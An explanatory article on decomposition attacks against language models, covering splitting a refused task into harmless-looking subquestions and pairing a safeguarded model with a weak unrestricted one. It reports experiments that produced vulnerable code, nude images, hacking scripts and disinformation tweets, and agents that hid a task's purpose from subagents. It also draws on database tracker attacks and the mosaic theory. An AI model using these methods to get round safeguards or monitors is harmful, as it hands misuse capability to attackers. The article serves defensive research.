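# Decomposition attacks: splitting a harmful task into questions that look harmless

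## What is a decomposition attack?

A decomposition attack is a way of misusing a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker splits a task the model would refuse into smaller questions that look harmless, asks them separately, and combines the answers elsewhere. Researchers call the pieces subquestions, or subtasks when the model works as an agent that writes code and operates tools. The attacker doesn't have to trick the model. Each answer may be one that the company running the model would gladly give to a student or an engineer, and the harm comes only from combining them.

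Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most services nevertheless rely on safeguards that check only the current request and not anything that came before it, which Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call "stateless" in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*.

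### How models refuse, and how researchers score attacks

After a model has learned to write, developers put it through refusal training. They give it many requests and reward it for declining the harmful ones and answering the rest. The model ends up with something like a boundary between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) consider this boundary brittle, because the training focuses much more on when to refuse than on what makes an answer dangerous. They gave o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training, two differently worded requests for the same technical information. It answered one in full and refused the other.

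Their replacement, which OpenAI built into GPT-5 in August 2025, shifts the focus from the prompt to the answer. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning (training by reward), one grader scores the answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1. The reward is the product, r = h × s, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues found that the method made answers safer on dual-use prompts, meaning those whose answers could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Choosing between the three responses is still hard for models. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models by keeping a task fixed and varying the apparent intent behind it, and some models changed their behaviour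 after a minor paraphrase.

For decomposition attacks, it matters more that both graders in this training evaluate only one prompt and one answer at a time. A correct explanation of how to calibrate a sensor will score well with both, as it should, whatever the person asking plans to build.

Many providers add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes such classifiers as a second layer of defence behind the model's own training. A guard model can check the main model's input, its output, or both. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, checked both in the experiments in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024). *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a general definition of a filter. Let P be the set of texts that the provider permits. The filter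 is a function f such that f(x) = x when x belongs to P, and otherwise f(x) = x′, where x′ is a permitted substitute such as an apology. A filter defined this way has a weakness, because f takes one text at a time.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its safeguards should have prevented. One well-known method, PAIR, uses a second language model to rewrite a refused request until a version succeeds. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and most studies count an attempt as successful if it produces one harmful output. Some check whether the reply opens with words of agreement. Others have another language model rate the reply and count it as harmful if the rating exceeds a threshold. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) write T_q for the set of forbidden answers to a question q. An attack scores 1 if the model's answer is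 in T_q and 0 otherwise, and the model counts as secure if no question leads to a score of 1.

By that standard, a model that never writes anything forbidden is perfectly secure, even though it may greatly help someone complete a forbidden task.

### Split, ask, combine

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a harmless analogy in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*. Someone who wants to build a robot asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Each question asks for something different, and none need mention a robot. The person asking about torque might be repairing an electric bicycle. But someone who has all the answers and knows how a robot's parts fit together has much of a design. A decomposition attack has the same structure, but its goal is something the provider forbids.

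The attacker splits the task by hand or with the help of a weak unrestricted model, which is less capable than the leading models but answers harmful requests. The weak model is usually open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run it privately and remove its refusals. The strong model, a capable one with safeguards, is used only to answer the subquestions. The attacker or the weak model then combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that attackers use both models because the strong one tends to refuse the task and the weak one does not know enough to do it.

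Experiments follow this scheme with small variations. Liao and colleagues used one open-weight model with its refusals removed to split each of 600 harmful aims into five questions and to combine the answers. The models under test only answered the questions. In Glukhov and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the attacking model could work in rounds and write new subquestions based on earlier answers, which is closer to how a person would work.

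In Liao and colleagues' notation, the strong model returns answers x₁ to x_k, and a composer C turns them into a result z = C(x₁, …, x_k). The provider's safeguards can inspect every answer but not z, because the composer runs on the attacker's side.

Not every harmful task lends itself to this. Sun and colleagues admit a task to their study only if it meets three conditions:

- The protected service refuses a direct request for it.
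- The attacker's own model cannot complete it without that service.
- That model can split it into two or more requests, each of which a stateless safeguard ought to allow, and no one of which is enough alone.

The second condition removes tasks for which a search engine or a freely available model would do. The third removes tasks with an indispensable step that is itself forbidden. It is the hardest to meet, because real attempts only approach such a clean split. When Liao and colleagues put their subquestions to eight models, the models answered about 90 percent of them with no sign of refusal. GPT-5.2 declined only 1.8 percent outright but withheld something in another 19 percent. Brown and colleagues had less success with difficult biosecurity questions. GPT-5 answered 48.3 percent of the pieces, compared with about 1 percent of the original questions. The subject matter probably accounts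 for much of the difference between the studies, since a fragment of a hard question about pathogens often still looks like a question about pathogens. In both studies, splitting made the task much easier to ask about but not wholly innocuous.

### Payload splitting and multi-turn jailbreaks

Two other techniques also break something up and are easily confused with decomposition attacks. In the first, payload splitting, the attacker cuts up a forbidden text, a telltale word or an instruction so that a filter does not recognise the fragments, and then has the model join them. The fragments may sit inside one prompt or arrive through several inputs. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, describes a hiring assistant that runs on a language model. An applicant scatters parts of a hidden instruction across a CV, the assistant joins them as it summarises the document, and the applicant gets a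 good rating regardless of qualifications. In payload splitting, then, the model assembles the complete malicious content and acts on it.

A multi-turn jailbreak leads a conversation towards a forbidden output. The early turns are harmless, and each later one goes a little further, until the model writes something it would have refused at the start. Crescendo, one of the attacks Brown and colleagues compare with decomposition, is an example.

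Both techniques need the model to do the forbidden thing in the end, so a good enough filter on its outputs and actions could stop the attack at the last step, however cleverly the attacker disguised the earlier ones. Sun and colleagues distinguish decomposition attacks by the fact that no individual answer need be prohibited. A reviewer with the complete log could therefore read the answers one by one and object to none of them.

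Papers do not always classify these attacks the same way. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) treats multi-turn jailbreaks as a form of payload splitting, because in both the attacker spreads harmful content across parts that the target model recombines. This grouping is reasonable, and it excludes decomposition attacks, in which the target model recombines nothing. Some attacks combine decomposition with jailbreaking. If an attacker asks every subquestion in one chat and then tells the same model to assemble the answers, the final step is a jailbreak, and a refusal at that point can still stop the attack.

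### What the provider can see

Researchers use the term "stateful monitor" for a safeguard that keeps a record of earlier requests and judges each new request together with them. How much this helps depends on which requests the provider can connect, and attackers have some control over that.

If an attacker asks all the subquestions in one conversation, the provider can inspect the whole sequence. Detection is harder when the attacker opens a new chat for each question, because a monitor limited to one session (a single conversation) can check only one harmless-looking question at a time. The provider still holds the records of every chat, and Brown and colleagues assume a defender who can follow one user's activity under a stable account. Liao and colleagues think searching across sessions is technically plausible, since AI companies already offer memory features that draw on old chats,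 but they warn that it would mean retaining and searching sensitive histories.

If an attacker uses several accounts, the provider may hold every relevant request without knowing that they belong together. Sun and colleagues introduce the term *linkable group* for a set of requests that the service can associate through account details, timing or routing, and *access coalition* for whoever pools the answers. One coalition can control many groups that the service cannot link. A monitor can also mistake several unrelated people who share a login for one suspicious person.

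An attacker can also spread the questions over several providers, so that no single company sees them all. Even a company that could identify its own customers perfectly would miss the questions sent elsewhere. Liao and colleagues list this splitting of a user's identity across providers as one of the gaps in their own defence.

These settings differ only in how the attacker asks the questions. In all of them, the provider does not see the splitting or the combining if the attacker does both elsewhere.

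### Where the idea comes from

Glukhov and colleagues set out the argument in a 2023 paper, when a common defence against harmful output was to have a second language model check for it. They doubted that better detection would solve the problem, and two of their reasons concern single texts. The first is Rice's theorem, a classical result about computation. It implies that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour is permitted, so no filter can be right about every piece of code. (They grant that the theorem does not strictly apply to real machines, whose memory is finite.) The second is that a model that follows instructions well enough could encrypt its answer so that the user can read it but the filter cannot.

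Their third reason is an attack they call Mosaic Prompts, which needs neither code nor encryption. Any complex text w consists of simpler expressions e₁ to e_n and a structure S that determines how they fit together, so that w = S({e₁, …, e_n}). The provider can forbid w but not all the simpler expressions, because at the extreme these are single letters, and a model that may not write letters is useless. So a user who knows S can request the expressions in separate contexts, each of which passes the filter, and then rebuild w. Glukhov and colleagues illustrate this with ransomware, which locks a victim's files for money and whose individual functions can be benign. They found a precedent in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots bound by laws against harming people each perform a step that seems innocent to them and together poison a man.

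The example of the letters also shows a limit of the argument. Someone who can assemble a dangerous text from the alphabet already knows the text and has learned nothing. The attack helps only if the answers contain something the attacker lacked, and the attacker knew or could find out how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues thought this would have to be judged case by case. They recommended treating decomposition attacks as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of waiting for a better classifier.

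They did not analyse filters that consider many inputs and outputs together, but expected Mosaic Prompts to get past those too. That expectation now looks too pessimistic as a general claim. Sun and colleagues interpret later work as showing that a monitor can block a task if it correctly groups all the requests that serve the task, so the difficulty shifts from judging texts to grouping them.

*Position* (2024), a peer-reviewed version of the argument, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Two other 2024 papers tested the idea experimentally. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, paired models that refuse harmful requests with weaker models. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, by Glukhov and colleagues, measured how much a model's answers raise an attacker's confidence in a forbidden answer. Both used a language model to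 propose the pieces, so the attacker no longer had to split the task by hand.

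## How did databases and secrecy law deal with harmless pieces that add up?

Statisticians and intelligence agencies faced this problem decades before chatbots existed. A census bureau wants to publish totals without exposing any household, and an intelligence agency that releases some documents worries about what a foreign analyst could infer by combining them. Database researchers proved theorems about how much a series of answers reveals. American courts developed the mosaic theory, a doctrine under which judges mostly defer to the agency.

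### The inference problem

A statistical database answers questions about groups, such as how many people hold a certain job or what they earn in total, but keeps individual records confidential. Each total still contains some information about the records behind it. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, point out that someone who correlates enough innocuous statistics can infer sensitive facts about one person, which is known as the inference problem. Ordinary access controls, which decide what files a user may open, don't solve it, because the user is allowed to request the totals. Denning and Denning, in *Data Security*, therefore treat inference controls as a separate safeguard, meant to stop people from deducing confidential information through a carefully designed series of queries.

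Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, worked through an example with an imaginary college that has twelve employees. Five of them are women:

| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
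| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

An outsider knows that Dodd is a female professor of computer science and wants to know her salary. The direct query, for the total pay of female computer science professors, matches only her. So the designers set a minimum group size, k = 2, and the query program rejects any query that matches fewer than two people. It also has to reject queries that match more than ten of the twelve people in the database. Otherwise the outsider could ask for the whole payroll ($194,000) and for the payroll without female computer science professors ($179,000), and subtract.

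Even with both limits in place, two permitted queries reveal Dodd's salary. The five women earn $90,000 in total, and the four who are not computer science professors earn $75,000, so Dodd earns the remaining $15,000. Asking for the two head counts, five and four, confirms that the difference is one person's salary.

The general method is called a tracker. Suppose the description C picks out the target and means "A and B". Here, A is "woman" and B is "computer science professor". The tracker T is "A and not B". Then q(C) = q(A) − q(T) for any total q. The method works whenever A and T each match a permitted number of people. Jan Schlörer described it for head counts, and Denning and colleagues later extended it to other statistics.

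They also found a version that requires no advance knowledge of anyone in the database. A general tracker is any description that matches at least 2k and at most n − 2k of the n people. In the college database, "man" qualifies because it matches seven people. The outsider adds the men's total ($104,000) to the women's ($90,000) to get the payroll ($194,000). The outsider then makes two padded queries, one for the total for everyone who is a man or a female computer science professor ($119,000) and one for the total for everyone who is a woman or a female computer science professor ($90,000). Together these count Dodd twice and every other employee once, so subtracting the payroll leaves her $15,000 salary. The same tracker works for any other forbidden query.

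### Limits on size and overlap, and auditing

The designers could raise k. No general tracker exists once k exceeds a quarter of the database, but a pair of descriptions used together can serve the same purpose until k reaches a third. Even when k is close to half and the program rejects nearly every query, trackers aimed at a particular person usually still exist. Denning and colleagues concluded that severe size limits would ruin the database as a source of statistics and still not secure its records.

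Trackers are also easy to find. Schlörer calculated that, if the values in each category are equally common, more than 99 percent of the possible groups will often work as trackers, so an attacker can find one by guessing. The variety that makes records worth studying also makes individuals easier to single out. In a medical database that Schlörer studied, ten characteristics were enough to tell 98 percent of the records apart.

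Another option is to limit overlap. The two totals for women share four people, so the program could reject any query whose group shares more than, say, one person with an earlier group. That stops this particular subtraction, but the outsider can still ask for:

- the total pay of women in computer science (Dodd and Irons, $18,000);
- the total pay of female professors in computer science or statistics (Dodd and Flynn, $37,000);
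- the total pay of women who are statisticians or computer science students (Flynn and Irons, $25,000).

No two groups share more than one person. Adding the totals that include Dodd and subtracting the one that doesn't gives $30,000, which is twice her salary. Larger groups and tighter limits would force the outsider to ask more questions, but they would also get in the way of ordinary work. For example, a personnel officer who has looked up the total for all women could not then look up the total for female professors.

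Auditing is more precise. The program keeps a log of the queries it has answered and treats each one as an equation. With salaries in thousands of dollars, and d, f and i for Dodd, Flynn and Irons, the first two answers above are d + i = 18 and d + f = 37. These two equations don't determine any of the salaries. The third, f + i = 25, would reveal all three, so the program rejects that query. A legitimate user who wants that total is refused because of what somebody else asked earlier.

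This audit has several gaps. Because it watches for exact values, it misses partial disclosures. For example, d + i = 18 shows that Dodd earns no more than $18,000, and Denning and colleagues count it as a compromise even if a questioner learns only what a value is *not*. The audit also doesn't account for what users already know. Irons knows her own salary, so she can work out Dodd's from a single permitted query for the total pay of women in computer science. And if two users pool their answers, the audit has to treat them as one user.

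A refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose a user learns that the highest salary among three people is $25,000, then asks for the highest among two of them. If one of the two earns $25,000, the program answers, because the answer reveals nothing new about the third person. If neither does, the answer would show that the third person earns $25,000, so the program refuses. A user who knows this rule can then infer the salary from the refusal. The program can avoid this by deciding whether to answer without looking at the data, but then it has to refuse more often.

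Still, an audit can catch things that checking each query separately cannot. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) rejected even sophisticated access controls as a solution to the inference problem, because they did not track what information the system had already given out. Stateless safeguards on language models have the same gap, which stateful monitors are meant to fill.

### Adding noise

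Denning and colleagues thought that complete secrecy was incompatible with exact statistics about arbitrary groups, and that database designers would have to relax one or the other. One way to relax exactness is to add a random error to each answer. The two totals for women might then come out as $93,000 and $71,000, making Dodd's apparent salary $22,000. An error of a few thousand dollars would hardly matter in the total for a payroll of thousands of people.

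If the program adds a new random error to each answer, an attacker can repeat the query and average out the errors. The program can prevent this by always giving the same answer to the same question, but the attacker can still ask many different questions whose answers depend on the same records.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim analysed this situation in 2003. Suppose a database holds one secret fact about each of n people, such as whether they have a certain disease. An attacker chooses many groups at random and asks how many people in each have the disease. Each answer may be wrong by up to E. Dinur and Nissim proved that if E is much smaller than √n, the attacker can reconstruct almost the entire database. The attack uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find a list of values that matches every answer to within E. A list that is wrong about a large share of the people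 would typically miscount a random group by on the order of √n. Errors much smaller than that can't hide the discrepancy, so any list that fits all the answers must be nearly right.

For 10,000 people, √n is 100. Ignoring constants, a database that answered thousands of such questions with errors of only a few people would protect almost no one's privacy, even though no single answer identified anybody. Researchers have since tried the attack on a statistical query system in real use.

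The result concerns accurate answers to many queries. A database that answers only a few can safely give more accurate answers, so later work includes the number of queries in its definition of safety.

### Differential privacy

Removing names from the records, another common defence, had also failed. Glukhov and colleagues note that researchers could still identify people whose combination of attributes was unique, especially with information from other sources. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, the discovery of reconstruction attacks led directly to differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006.

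Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what the database gives out. Let M be the randomised procedure that produces an answer, and let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so any result is at most about 11 percent more likely with a person's real record than with a different one. An attacker who sees the answer therefore learns little about that person, whatever else the attacker knows. For a head count, the usual method is to add random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, which is ten people when ε is 0.1.

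The guarantee weakens with each query. Suppose the database answers k queries, each with parameter ε and fresh noise. A person's record can change the probability of each answer by a factor of up to e^ε. These factors multiply, so the record can change the probability of the whole series by a factor of up to e^(kε), and the k queries together are kε-differentially private. This is called basic composition, and it holds even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answers. After 50 queries at 0.1, the total is 5. A series of answers could then be up to e⁵, or about 148, times likelier with one version of a person's record than with another, which is a weak guarantee. Under more refined theorems, the total grows more slowly, roughly with √k, if one accepts a small probability that the guarantee fails.

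People who run such systems choose a total, often called a privacy budget, and divide it among the queries. To keep the total at 0.1 over 50 head counts, each query gets 0.002, and the typical error in each count rises from ten people to 500. Once the budget runs out, the database has to stop answering or accept a weaker guarantee. Users who might share their answers all have to draw on the same budget, because ten accounts with separate budgets could together use ten times as much.

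Differential privacy quantifies the conflict between useful answers and secrecy but doesn't remove it. According to *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, the noise that differential privacy requires is in some cases close to the minimum needed to prevent reconstruction attacks.

### The mosaic theory in American courts

Intelligence agencies usually cannot calculate what releasing information would reveal. They have relied instead on the looser argument that an adversary may be able to combine items that seem insignificant, and that an outsider cannot judge which ones matter.

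An early statement of the idea appears in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, wanted to write about the agency. The court let the CIA review his manuscripts first and block classified information that was not already public. It also held that courts should not review whether the information deserved its classification, partly because a fact that looks "trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone who knows the context, and judges do not know enough about foreign intelligence to tell. Judge Craven agreed with the result but would have allowed review, with the classification presumed reasonable unless the challenger proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence.

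The D.C. Circuit's *Adele Halkin et al. v. Richard Helms* (1978) made the image of a mosaic well known. Opponents of the Vietnam War had sued over the interception of their communications by the National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals intelligence. The government refused to say whether it had intercepted any particular person's messages. The court accepted the refusal, comparing modern intelligence work to assembling a mosaic from thousands of small, innocent-looking pieces.

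The inference is easier to follow in the Supreme Court case *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Two people had used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, to ask who had carried out MKULTRA. This was a CIA programme of research into controlling human behaviour, and at least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers had taken part. The agency released the grant proposals and contracts but withheld the names of all the researchers and of 21 institutions. The Court held that the researchers were protected intelligence sources. It also let the agency withhold the names of their institutions, because someone familiar with the research could work out from a university's name who had done it. This is close to the database problem, because the protected names form a list and one can say which extra fact would expose them.

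Later claims were often broader. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, public interest groups asked for the names of people the government had detained. The D.C. Circuit (2003) let the Justice Department withhold them, accepting that a full list could give terrorist groups a composite picture of the investigation. Judge Tatel dissented, objecting that the majority had deferred too readily to the government.

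### Classification by compilation

The executive branch applies the same idea under stricter rules. Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the order's ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it. Those standards require an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. If there is significant doubt about whether something needs to be classified, the official must leave it unclassified.

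The rule predates 2009. The previous order contained an identical clause, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it reported that the Navy had told its classifiers to pay more attention to compilations.

The rule can keep a compiled document in a safe, but it can't stop an outsider from collecting the same unclassified items and compiling them again. Officials could instead classify one of the items that the deduction depends on, but that would restrict something harmless in itself. Quist argues in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that classification is costly, so governments should use it only for information that warrants protection and that they can keep from an adversary. Items already in circulation don't meet the second condition.

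### Pozen's criticism

David Pozen, then a law student, published the best-known critique of the mosaic theory in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005. He argued that agencies applied the theory in ways nobody could test, and that judges should examine claims based on it more closely. He did not dispute that people can combine harmless facts into revealing ones. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, he said the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse.

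To show that a document is harmless, a requester would have to know the other pieces and what they reveal. The agency will not disclose them, and the judge may not know enough to ask about them. Almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, so an agency can nearly always cite that possibility as a reason to withhold one. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers the theory uncontroversial as a description of the world, but notes that governments usually offer it as an argument for doing something. The description alone cannot show that a particular document is dangerous. The law and policy site Just Security reports that the government invoked the theory increasingly often after September 11 to resist requests for information.

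A mosaic claim can be tested by giving the supposedly dangerous pieces to an independent analyst and seeing what the analyst works out. In a 1982 article, William Webster, then director of the FBI, described what he called a test by the bureau, "Operation Mosaic", involving seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act. Judge Williams recounts this in a later opinion. Researchers who study decomposition attacks can repeat such a test many times, with a weaker model as the analyst.

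### What carries over to language models

The database work supports the objection to filters that inspect one answer at a time. In decomposition attacks too, an attacker may need only one missing fact, and a refusal can confirm that a question was close to something sensitive. Glukhov and colleagues propose a counterpart to differential privacy called information censorship, which limits expected leakage.

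But the database researchers had a big advantage, because they could define the secret exactly. Dodd's salary is one number in one record, and an auditing program can calculate whether a set of answers determines it. Dangerous knowledge can't be defined so exactly. Experts may agree that complete instructions for a weapon are dangerous but disagree about whether a general explanation of one step is. There is also no formula for when someone has learned enough, because that depends on the person's skill, equipment and patience as well as on the answers.

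Differential privacy also protects the wrong thing for this purpose, because it hides what each record contributes while letting people learn general facts from all the records together. A medical study can establish that smoking causes cancer without revealing whether a given participant smokes. An attacker usually wants a general fact from a language model, such as how a chemical process works, and that fact appears in many of the model's training texts. Limiting each text's influence during training would leave the fact available.

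Noise is also harder to use in technical explanations than in statistics. A small error in a count of thousands seldom matters to an honest statistician, who cares about the group. In a technical explanation, an error large enough to hinder an attacker would also hinder a student.

Secrecy law is closer to the AI case in one respect, because an agency often has to judge a body of knowledge with unclear boundaries. An AI company that refused questions because they *might* be parts of something dangerous would be making the kind of claim Pozen criticised, and its users would have even less chance to contest it. The executive order sets a better standard. By that standard, a company that blocks a set of harmless-looking requests should be able to name the task they serve together and explain what the combined answers provide that the separate answers do not.

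Finally, the holder of a confidential database or a classified file may be the only source of what is in it, while a language model's knowledge comes largely from texts that other people can read. In Marchetti's case, the court let him repeat classified information that was already public, since he had as much right to it as anyone else. An AI company can't treat every useful answer as a leak, but it also can't dismiss the risk just because the information is public, since a model can find, explain and correct things that would take a novice months to piece together from the literature.

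## How can a refusing model and a weaker unrestricted one be misused together?

Many harmful tasks consist mostly of difficult but ordinary work, plus a fairly easy malicious step. An attacker can give the ordinary work to a strong model, which has no reason to refuse it, and the malicious step to a weak unrestricted model, which could not have done the rest. Jones and colleagues tested this approach in a 2024 paper, revised for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. In one experiment, the strong model wrote a sound program and the weak model edited a security flaw into it.

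Using two models lets an attacker complete a wider range of tasks. Glukhov and colleagues considered a single censored model answering every piece, so every piece had to be acceptable to that model. With a weak unrestricted model available, a task can include a step that no safeguarded model would perform, as long as the weak model is capable of it.

### Why the attacker needs limits

In Jones and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has a set of models, M, and at most N turns. On each turn the attacker reviews everything so far, chooses a model m from M and a prompt x, and receives an output o = m(x). A test r(o) equals 1 if the output is what the attacker wanted, such as a working malicious script, and 0 otherwise. The attacker wins on the first output that scores 1. If M contains only one model, this is ordinary misuse.

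An attacker's success is only informative if the attacker's own abilities are limited, because a programmer who can already write the malicious script could succeed by asking any model to copy it. Jones and colleagues describe two situations in which attackers are limited. Someone who wants to automate misuse must fix one procedure in advance and apply it to every case, and some tasks may be too hard for any human to do unaided. The experiments mainly test automation, so their success rates are for a fixed procedure with nobody correcting mistakes along the way. A skilled person might get better results from the same models, though that person might also need less help from them.

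Jones and colleagues call a model safe for a given task if it fails to do the task by itself, either because it refuses or because it isn't capable enough. They chose this definition because developers usually test for safety that way. They object to defining a safe model as one that always refuses to produce malicious output, because a simple spell-checker would then be unsafe, since it doesn't refuse to process harmful text. That definition would also count a new strong model as safe even if it gave existing open models dangerous abilities.

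### Hiding flaws in code

An attacker might offer an open-source project a useful program with a hidden flaw, then exploit the flaw once people run it. To test this, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, write 100 programming problems and three possible vulnerabilities for each, for 300 examples in total. An attempt succeeded only if the script solved the problem as specified and contained the chosen vulnerability.

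They paired three Claude 3 models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from least to most capable) with five open-weight models. These are the success rates with Opus, in percent:

| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, task split in two | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 49.7 |
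| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 31.3 |

Opus alone scored zero, with or without splitting.

The middle column is a control in which the same model writes the sound program and then edits it to add the flaw. Without this control, a reader couldn't tell whether the attacker gained from using two models or just from working in two steps. Working in two steps barely helped Llama 2 70B, and it made Mistral and Mixtral worse.

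The control also helps explain why Llama 2 70B failed alone, which was from a lack of ability more than from safety training. Asked directly, it returned no script 46 percent of the time, which Jones and colleagues counted as refusal. When it did the task in two steps, that figure fell to 3 percent, but it still succeeded only 3.3 percent of the time. Claude's code made up for that lack of ability.

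The result for Mixtral is much weaker. Its gain from 25.3 to 31.3 percent is about 1.6 times the combined standard error, assuming the two rates are independent, so chance could account for it. The pair beat the control by 15 points, but an attacker would compare it with the best way of using Mixtral alone, which is to ask once. Mixtral did slightly worse paired with Haiku than alone.

Some of these pairs include a model that was unsafe for many of the examples by itself, by Jones and colleagues' definition. Mistral 7B and Mixtral each succeeded alone about a quarter of the time. Llama 2 70B and Opus are the clearest case of two models that almost always fail separately but often succeed together.

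GPT-4 graded the scripts on whether each would do the task without further changes and whether someone could exploit the flaw. Hiring security experts to label all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the paper's authors had trouble judging the code without a language model's help. The researchers kept GPT-4 out of the models under test so that it couldn't favour its own work, but it could still have favoured Claude's. The scripts from the pairs began as Claude's code, so a grader that overrated polished code would have inflated the pairs' scores. Claude had also written the problems. Jones and colleagues acknowledge the limits of synthetic problems and an automatic grader, but reply that they did not optimise the attack against the grader and that these limits can't easily explain a jump from 3 to 43 percent. That is a good answer for Llama 2 70B but does little to settle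 the doubt about Mixtral.

### Images, hacking scripts and tweets

In the code experiment, a person found a natural way to divide the task and used it for all 300 examples. Jones and colleagues call this manual decomposition. They also used it to create explicit images. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 produced a realistic scene, and the open model Stable Diffusion v1.5 altered it to show nudity.

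The experiments used automated decomposition for tasks with no obvious dividing line. The weak model proposes three harmless tasks related to the malicious one, the strong model solves them, and the weak model attempts the original task with the solutions as references. The harmless tasks don't have to be parts of the malicious one, because their solutions serve as worked examples.

The table shows success rates in percent. The image task pairs DALL-E 3 as the strong model with Stable Diffusion as the weak one. The other tasks use Claude 3 Opus as the strong model, with Mixtral as the weak model for scripts and Mistral 7B for tweets.

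| Task | Weak model, one request | Weak model, task split | Weak and strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images: everyday activities | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Images: unrealistic settings | 2.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 |
| Images: yoga on a beach | 0.0 | 12.0 | 54.0 |
| Hacking scripts | 10.8 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| Tweets aimed at one user | 47.3 | 68.0 | 71.7 |
| Tweets aimed at two users | 17.7 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

The image results are useful because they don't depend on GPT-4. Jones and colleagues labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing how each was made. With 100 prompts in each group, the gains over Stable Diffusion alone for the unrealistic settings and the beach scenes are well outside the error bars.

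On the 130 hacking tasks, Mixtral went from about 14 working scripts to 28. Mistral 7B never got above 6.2 percent with any of the Claude models. Automated decomposition is harder for the weak model, which has to think of useful exercises and then apply their solutions to a different problem. That may be why Mistral gained so much less here than on vulnerable code, where it only had to edit a finished program.

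Claude 3 Haiku behaved differently from the larger Claude models on the hacking tasks. When asked directly, it refused about 85 percent of the time and succeeded 3.8 percent of the time. In the control, Haiku invented the exercises, solved them and then attempted the malicious task itself. Its refusals fell to about 55 percent and its success rate rose to 10.8 percent. Because the safeguarded model performed the malicious step, better refusal training could have stopped it, which is not true when a weak model performs that step.

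The tweet experiment is the furthest from real misuse. It aimed to write tweets that would make particular users think worse of a politician. GPT-4 simulated the users, based on the histories of accounts that had belonged to a Russian disinformation operation, and judged how they would react. For a single user, splitting the task raised Mistral's success rate from 47.3 to 68.0 percent, and adding Opus raised it by less than four points more, about one standard error. Comparing only Mistral without splitting to the two models together would therefore overstate Opus's contribution. Opus made more difference when the tweets had to work on two users at once.

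### Newer models working as agents

Jones and colleagues collected their results in April and May 2024, and models have improved greatly since. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried a similar division of labour with agents. The paper is mainly about a monitor for such attacks, but they first had to check that the attack could solve hard tasks. They tested the attack on ten difficult exercises from Cybench, a collection of security puzzles in which the solver has to extract a hidden string from a program or system.

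OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of the ten exercises alone. As a supervisor, it received the whole task and gave narrow subtasks to subagents running on GPT-5.2, a stronger OpenAI model. The subagents did not see the overall task. This arrangement solved 36.7 percent of the exercises when the supervisor presented the subtasks as ordinary engineering work and 40.0 percent when it didn't, so concealment lowered the success rate only slightly. The rate was 23.3 percent with three subagents, peaked with ten and fell to 20.0 percent with twenty.

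In the 2024 code experiment, the weak model carried out the malicious edit itself. In the 2026 attack, it mainly plans the task and combines the results, while the stronger model does most of the technical work from prompts that don't reveal what the work is for.

But GPT-5.2 was not refusing these exercises outright. Brown and colleagues (2026) report its direct performance for a set of twelve tasks, which seems to be the same ten plus two more. They ran each task three times under five conditions:

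- gpt-oss-120b alone solved 0 percent.
- GPT-5.2 alone, given the task directly, solved 44.4 percent.
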